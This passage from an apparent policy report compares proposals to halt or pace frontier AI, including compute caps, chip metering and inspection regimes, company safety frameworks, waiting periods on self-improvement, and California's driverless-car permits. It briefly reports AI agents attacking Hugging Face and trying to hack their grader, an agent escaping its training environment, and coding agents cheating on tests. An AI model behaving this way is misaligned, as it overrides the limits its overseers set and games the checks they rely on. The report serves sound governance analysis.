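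An emergency shutdown would still depend on the developer or the data centre carrying it out. Another LessWrong reader observed that either may hesitate because shutting down a model is costly for them, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. That seems a sensible change. The same reader supposed that ControlAI meant to give the regulator the switch eventually, through controls built into the chips.

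### Phases 1 and 2: Stability and Flourishing

A national ban gives developers a reason to move abroad, and a country that follows the rules while its rivals do not will soon doubt that compliance is worthwhile. Phase 1 is meant to keep the restrictions in place despite these pressures. ControlAI proposes an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would monitor stocks of computing power, check that each country licenses its developers and let countries monitor one another. Inspectors could start with large data centres, which are already visible because they are expensive, use a lot of power and rely on chips from very few suppliers. Later, the chips themselves might report how much computation a training run has used and whether the firm's licence is still valid.

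Alongside the inspectors, ControlAI proposes a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Its staff could do more advanced research than private companies, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets, and would share results with member countries after proving them safe. GUARD would give countries a reason to join and ambitious researchers a lawful place to work.

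The offer is weaker than it looks. Miotti's interviewer asked what a country such as Nigeria would receive, given that an AI able to design medicines might also design pathogens. Miotti accepted that some results would go only to member governments, through special channels. A government that joined would therefore give up its own advanced AI in exchange for a share of the results GUARD's managers judged safe to share.

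Phase 2 depends on both the ban and the international system holding. Its goal is "transformative AI under human control", which ControlAI distinguishes from superintelligence. Most of the work would go into developing a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it. Miotti compares this to temperature, which people could feel long before scientists learned to measure it through patient experiment. With a comparable scale for intelligence, engineers could find the level at which a system could overpower people, subtract a safety margin, and build systems up to the resulting limit.

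ControlAI says much less about how the phases end. Phase 0 has a duration but no criterion for moving to Phase 1, and its prohibitions have to continue through Phase 1, which exists to make them last. Phase 1 would presumably end when the international system is stable. But a treaty that has held for ten years can still fail, and the plan's summary doesn't specify how to measure stability or who would declare it. Phase 2 has no end point. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, the world should wait as long as it takes to solve the problem, and that 20 years gives people a figure to rally around. ControlAI leaves open what happens if the science is still unfinished in year 20, or if people ever go beyond controllable tools.

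The futurist David Wood suggested a partial remedy in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024). He considers ControlAI's list of restrictions as good a starting point as any he has seen. Under his proposal, governments would first forbid the specific steps that might lead to superintelligence. If the science of intelligence went badly, they would halt every general improvement in AI, and if it went well, they would let a single body in the world proceed. Wood does not say how to tell good progress from bad, but he outlines both an advancement criterion and a rollback rule, which ControlAI could adopt without changing anything else.

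By 2026 ControlAI's campaign centred on the prohibition. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), Miotti advocated a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans, compared it with tobacco regulation, and discussed how to inform lawmakers and the public. Phase 0 has the same aim. A campaign can proceed without the later phases, but a government that adopted only the ban would have no agreed way to end the halt.

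### A cap that an agency could raise

Aguirre, by contrast, sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He calls systems with one of these qualities, and many with two, Tool AI, meaning AI that people can use and control rather than AI that competes with or replaces them. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine all three qualities and leave Tool AI alone.

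Governments would halt AI development mainly through two caps on computation. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run a trained model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The second cap equals the output of about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A cluster of that size would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sketches how the caps could come into force. The United States government would ask companies to stop any training run expected to exceed the cap, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year it would require companies to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chip makers to build in controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agency like the IAEA, and hardware would eventually report its use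 directly to that agency. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if that seemed safe, for instance if developers could offer something close to a mathematical proof of safety.

The hardware controls concern where a chip is, which other chips it may connect to and how much it has calculated. A station at a known location can check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. A limit on connections keeps someone from secretly joining small clusters into a large one. With metering, the chip performs a fixed amount of calculation and then needs new permission to continue. Aguirre would reserve the strictest version, which requires regular permission from a remote controller, for fast-linked clusters that can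 exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly a thousand H100s.

Below the caps, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. Developers and operators of systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous would be strictly liable, so that a victim need not prove fault, and jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from any one of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system qualifies for a safe harbour. One covers models trained and operated at a tenth of the caps or less. Others cover AI that is weak (roughly, below a human expert at its tasks), narrow, or unable to act much without a person. These exemptions give firms a reason to build qualifying systems without being ordered to. Liability works less well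 against human extinction, the catastrophe that worries Aguirre most, because no company could pay damages for it and no victims would survive to claim them.

The rules also get stricter with each higher tier. The Future of Life Institute scores a system from 0 to 3 by how many of the three qualities it has to a high degree. Its example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, scores 1 because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre adds a fourth tier for anything over the caps.

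| Tier | What falls into it | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three qualities | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One of them | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Two of them | Registration with the national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and proof that people can control the system and switch it off |
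| 4 | Any system above either compute cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap | Forbidden |

Counting how many of the three qualities a system has makes the scheme easy to apply, but it treats the qualities as interchangeable. A bot that bids in online auctions scores 1 for autonomy, the same score that a narrow system that designs viruses better than any biologist gets for intelligence. Both fall in Tier 1, where only the wording "depends on the risk" distinguishes them, so a regulator would need another scale within that tier.

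### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or spending more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing one. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them. People could keep using existing models, even those trained above the limit. ControlAI would start requiring a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the main limit, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times the limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP too, but only imposes additional duties at that level.

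The signatories do not trust each other, so much of the agreement concerns verification. Countries would find and register their AI chips and move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor its use. A cluster just under the limit would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Aguirre's caps include no such ban. Research is far harder to inspect than a building, since a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, so Scher and colleagues rely on several methods together, including interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

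The halt would last until AI development can proceed without three dangers: superintelligence with the wrong aims, instability between states, and misuse by malicious people. The condition includes no test for whether these dangers have gone, so a country that wanted to resume would have to persuade the others that they had. Misuse has never been eliminated for any powerful technology, so the condition, read strictly, could make the halt permanent. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offers similar clauses as an illustration and expects governments to spread them over several treaties.

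As a milder alternative, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends oversight above a compute threshold and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if they find the risks unacceptable. This is in effect an if-then commitment in which outside institutes, rather than the developer, decide when to stop.

Apart from the numbers, the three plans differ most in who would reopen development and on what evidence.

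| Part | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of powerful AI, data centres and firms that build on licensed models | AI systems by tier, and makers and owners of AI chips | AI training, AI chips and dangerous research |
| Limits | No superintelligence for 20 years; four prohibitions; licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; reports from 10²² FLOP |
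| People's powers | Refuse or withdraw licences; order a shutdown; delete systems | Withhold a chip's permission to calculate; sue; prosecute | Inspect registered chips; forbid training and research |
| Advancement criterion | A stable international system, then a science that can predict what AI will do; no test for either | Strong evidence of safety, perhaps close to proof | Development can proceed without the three dangers; no test |
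| Who decides | National regulators and an international commission; nobody named for the change of phase | An international agency with its member countries | The coalition of signatories |
| Rollback | Sanctions on individual developers; no return to an earlier phase | The agency lowers the caps | Stricter thresholds if AI methods improve |

Aguirre's plan comes closest to a complete phased framework because the same agency can raise or lower the same number. His criterion for raising it is extremely demanding, since it requires a kind of proof that nobody has produced for a large general-purpose model.

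### Is compute the right thing to limit?

Critics of all three plans say that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and a reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres can't stop algorithms from improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million in 20 years. A model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP when the halt began, the whole of Aguirre's allowance, would need about 10²¹ FLOP 20 years later. That is below even MIRI's reporting level, and 16 H100s could do it in under a day.

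A real halt would slow this decline, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. But no fixed limit could remain effective through 20 years of it, and none of the proposals relies on one. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that longer calculation after training challenges limits on compute but does not invalidate them, and pointed to the prohibitions and the comparison with remote workers as additional defences. Aguirre's agency would lower its caps, and Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that thresholds in general should trigger further scrutiny and have some mechanism for being updated, rather than being an end in themselves.

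These replies work only if the plans become more intrusive. If the compute threshold keeps falling, inspectors would start with a few enormous data centres, move on to university clusters and could eventually have to inspect equipment that a small business might own. Compute limits are therefore much easier to justify as a way to delay AI development for some years than as a way to restrain it for decades, and Phase 2's science of intelligence has to succeed before the threshold falls too far.

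### What would people lose by waiting?

Wood reports two standard objections to any halt. The first is that it may delay benefits such as new medicines and cheap energy. Advanced AI might solve problems such as cancer, ageing and climate change, and might even help against badly designed superintelligence. The second is that a halt needs an impossible degree of cooperation for an implausibly long time. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm it expects from losing control is great enough.

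Wood says that "passive" AIs, kept short of superintelligence, can deliver most of AI's benefits. Miotti similarly expected existing kinds of AI to transform work and education within five to ten years, even if nobody built anything close to superintelligence. GUARD would continue the riskier research. Aguirre points to tools such as AlphaFold.

The answer fits Aguirre's plan best, because his caps leave a great deal of room and his tiers are lenient towards narrow systems. It fits ControlAI's plan less well, because that plan forbids AIs from improving AIs. AlphaFold counts as a found system because it was trained, not written by hand, so a language model that played a major part in designing a better AlphaFold would break the rule. The loss is greatest under MIRI's draft, which keeps today's applications but rules out larger successors, including any that would have been harmless. Wood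 acknowledges that a halt on all improvement would be harder to sell, because people would no longer believe that today's AI can grow into something that provides abundance. None of the three plans includes an estimate of the loss. Comparing it with the danger would require knowing how many people the delayed medicines would have saved and how much each year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, and estimates of both vary enormously.

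### Who watches the inspectors?

An agency that could see every large computer in the world and switch some of them off would hold a great deal of power. Miotti's interviewer asked whether this was unacceptable authoritarian control. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their garden either, and few people regard this as tyranny. He also argued that restraint now would mean less surveillance later, because if dangerous models spread to millions of homes, governments could prevent disaster only by watching all those homes, whereas today they can watch a few data centres. This is a good argument for acting early, unless the threshold falls so low that governments have to inspect homes anyway.

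Aguirre's controls apply to specialised AI hardware, and the strictest ones only to large clusters, so they would not cover ordinary laptops. A meter has to count calculations but need not reveal what they are for. But a government that can make a rival's chips stop working could use that power as a weapon, whatever its reasons for acquiring it. Countries that do not make chips would also have to trust those that do.

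GUARD raises the problem more sharply. A LessWrong reader described ControlAI's plan as a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, which is harsh but roughly accurate. Wood later wrote in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) that the few people who control nearly superhuman AI might threaten everyone else even if the AI obeys them, because anyone in that position would come under pressure to protect their power. He was thinking mainly of private company owners. An international laboratory like GUARD would replace several such groups with one that answers to governments, and whether that is safer depends on how well those governments can supervise it.

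Aguirre calls concentrated power "a real concern" and asks how to reduce it without weakening safety and security. ControlAI would address it largely through independent regulators with staggered terms and members from opposing parties. That design suits the United States but has no obvious equivalent in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party, and all three plans need China to take part. China accepts IAEA inspectors in its civil nuclear industry, which suggests that a treaty could require competent outside inspection without requiring domestic regulators to be independent of their government.

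## How do AI developers propose to pace their own progress?

Frontier AI developers already restrain themselves to some extent without a treaty. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a policy for testing new models for dangerous abilities, comparing the results with capability thresholds, and then adding the required safeguards or holding the model back. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and proposed slowing down AI development itself.

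### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's decision about its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with only the internet scored about 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its policy to require the stricter safeguards. It released the model with filters that block help with such weapons and with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

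Here, doubt counted against the model, a stricter rule than the usual if-then commitment. But Anthropic chose the test and the threshold, and its own executives decided what the result meant.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of employees reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) adds early-warning tests so that the company can prepare before a model reaches a critical level. Staff review a safety case before release and, if a model could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use too. Anthropic now presents much of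 its safety argument in long published risk reports.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves AI are the most relevant to pacing. A model counts as High if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It counts as Critical if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The proposals of 2026 mostly concern the considerable progress possible between those two levels.

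### The case for slowing down

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since much of it may be trivial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced a better one after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety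 concerns*.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported an early September post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

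Less than a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

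Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first asked for one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year had little ability to act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of dangerous aims was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that delaying critical AI capabilities by a year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent that time on alignment.

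His plan has three steps:

1. each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

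Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He has good reason to want them, because although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Companies and governments can take the three steps in any order and do not have to show anything at one step before starting the next, so the steps are not a phased framework.

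### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with five principles. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
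| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models; the government can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access |
| A speed limit | A new and significantly more capable model may not help to improve later ones until a waiting period has passed |
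| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

Amodei had already proposed compulsory testing in June, modelled on aviation regulation. Together, the second and fifth principles are much stronger than that proposal. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in the second part of *AI* (2026), calls them close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a company from creating a model at all. The largest difference between this outline and the safety frameworks is that a public body would decide instead of the company's executives.

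Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also wants the government to be able to block models. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he thinks leaving the decisions to companies would be worse.

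He disagrees with the fifth principle. In September Amodei had considered two ways to pace the frontier: a cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable, and thresholds that a model may pass only with matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers thresholds because, as Parekh explains, they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap merely slows everyone down. Lifland prefers the cap for now. An inspector can measure how much compute a company uses for research, although the two may argue about what counts as research. Judging whether safeguards "match" a new ability is much harder. Amodei's rule has the form of an advancement criterion, but his outline does not define a match, so an agency would have to.

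### What does a waiting period buy?

The fourth principle is the newest. AI already does routine work for AI developers, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei does not object to that. But he considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous and wants a line somewhere between the two. ControlAI would forbid AIs to play a major role in improving AIs, which requires someone to decide what "major" means. Amodei would let models do the work but delay each new model. He calls the delay a "control rod", after the rods that limit the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

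Anthropic is trying a self-imposed 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, according to the first part of *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei suggests that a law start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially.

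People could disagree about which research qualifies for the safety exemption. Suppose a new model finds why coding agents cheat on their tests, and engineers use the answer to train the next generation. This counts as safety research because the next models will be more honest, but they will also write better programs, which the wait is supposed to delay.

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much capability a company's researchers go without during the wait. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (109.5 days). At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/109.5) in a wait of *d* days. The best public models have horizons of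 up to about 27 hours. The table gives the horizon that the trend would predict for the newest model if a company's researchers had to work with a 27-hour model during the wait.

| Wait | Growth in task horizon | Horizon of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 29.5 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 39.5 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | 48 hours |

So a 14-day wait withholds very little, and a 90-day wait withholds nearly one doubling of the horizon. But these percentages describe the tool that researchers go without, and they do not translate directly into time gained. A model with a 77% longer horizon does not speed up research by 77%, because experiments also need chips and people still choose many of the experiments. METR's trend already includes any help AI gives its developers, so a wait long enough to matter would also flatten the trend. Models also arrive in jumps. On this trend, a company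 that trains a frontier model only every six months would roughly triple the horizon each time, and would go without the whole improvement during the wait.

The biggest omission is that research continues with the previous model during the wait. Estimating the effect requires a model of the whole process, and two analyses use the one built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Under these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence arrives 126 days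 later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they share a model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions.

In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by two days or slightly more, presumably because slower research also postpones the next model. If that rate held, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months, about twice the upper end of Amodei's range. Amodei's argument depends on gaining a year or two, so his proposal for an agency that can lengthen the wait is essential to it.

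The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar verdict with simpler arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even then, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

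Lifland is less critical and considers 14 days too short but still worthwhile, partly because a company that practises waiting will learn how to do it. Waiting requires staff to sort projects into those that may use the new model and those that may not, and somebody has to check. If Anthropic publishes the results or lets its embedded evaluators report them, a government that wanted to impose a 90-day wait on all developers could learn from the problems that arose.

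### OpenAI's rising limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. This is their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

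A limit set relative to human capability can rise because developers find better safety methods or because people become more capable, perhaps with the help of AI. Altman and Brockman add that a developer should pass each capability threshold only after showing that it has sufficient safeguards. This requirement to show safeguards first is closer to a phased framework than most company policies are.

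OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. That is a sensible start because a developer that can no longer follow its model's work has little hope of checking any other safeguard.

Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks most of the other parts. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. The proposal also has no date. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

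OpenAI offers its proposal as a starting point for shared standards and says society has to decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It is a little harsh to fault the proposal for not setting a number, since a company that announced one by itself would have been accused of setting the rules for everyone. But that does not explain why the proposal gives no one the job of applying the number. Suppose monitors catch 95 of every 100 planted acts of sabotage by one model and only 80 by its successor. Altman and Brockman don't say who should decide whether 80 is enough, so the decision falls to a company that has already paid for the successor. Amodei, by contrast, wants an agency that could stop the training run.

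### Two training delays

Both companies had already accepted delays. In September, OpenAI suspended work on training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. It says the suspension came "at a real competitive cost". The suspension resembles a rollback in a phased framework because an incident triggered it, although OpenAI chose both the trigger and the remedy.

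Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and has paused general release of new ones until its filters against misuse improve.

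Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Lifland's model estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose its place at the front of the market in six weeks while its researchers continue to develop better methods and lose little of the progress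 that worries Lifland. A pause in pretraining gives a developer time to secure its next model but does little to slow the field.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock exchange.

### Critics and replies

Companies that write rules for their own industry may write them to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examined an earlier OpenAI plan from June 2026 with this in mind. It found that OpenAI had worked out preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on (Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Such a plan could free a company from state rules years before anyone builds the system meant to replace them.

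Amodei's outline is less open to this charge. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had followed the rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, otherwise a severe critic, strongly agrees with him on both points (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic would still benefit if a law made its rivals bear costs it had already accepted, but this is no reason to reject an otherwise sound rule.

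Others think there is no need to slow down. Parekh recalls that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Amodei's September proposal and that officials in Washington called it a hoax. Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its successors without people, but he replies that it may soon be able to, and that the Hugging Face attack has already happened. METR's finding also supports his case, because it suggests that AI was speeding up its own development well before full recursive self-improvement. A rule that applied only once a model could build its successor entirely alone would take effect after people had lost the ability to follow the process.

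Critics most often complain that the proposals are too weak. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and argues that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example makes everyone else race too. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, though it also lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices. He thinks the example justifies the added speed, because competitors copy a safety practice once they see it attracting good recruits.

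Häggström objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Amodei replies that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits.

Lifland accepts that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would therefore pause AI research now, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei writes mostly as if a slowdown in democratic countries could make the risk very small. They disagree largely about how long alignment will take, and nobody has good evidence on that. Amodei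 says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would persuade it.

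## How is autonomy extended in stages for vehicles and software agents?

The proposals to pace AI development are only months old, too new to judge by their results. Self-driving cars have a longer record. California let companies test them with a person behind the wheel from September 2014 and without one from April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, and one large operator has lost its permission to run them. Software agents are starting to gain autonomy in similar stages, with far fewer rules.

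### What do the SAE levels measure?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of driving automation by how the person and the machine divide the work.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes at once |
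| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing while the conditions last |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and hours they designed the system for. A shuttle that circles a campus at 15 mph and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be Level 4.

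A car's automation level describes what its makers designed it to do, so a badly made Level 4 car is still Level 4. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A regulator who approved cars by level alone would have let it onto the road.

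A vehicle's automation level determines which law applies. California's permits for autonomous vehicles cover Levels 3 to 5, so a company doesn't need one if a person remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla began what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, but CBT News reports that human drivers operated the cars with Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles with the state since 2019 and held only the permit for testing with a safety driver, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Very capable software can therefore reach the public at Level 2 without passing any of the state's phases, and its safety then depends on whether the driver pays attention.

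### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules in April 2026. A company that wants to run driverless cars must test them with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to serve the public (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

**Testing with a safety driver.** California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. The company files a safety case, shows that it can pay $5 million in damages, and lists every car with its software version. A trained driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

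Before testing without a driver, the company must cover 50,000 miles with safety drivers throughout the domain it wants to use. Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles, of which 400,000 may be in other states. The company must also report the collisions, hard braking and system failures from those tests, and tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles. During driverless testing, it has to keep a communication link to each car, answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and order its fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. It still may not charge for rides at this stage.

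**Public deployment.** California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles, this time without a driver, and a safety case for public service. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operating domain. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The permit has no expiry date. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules do not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

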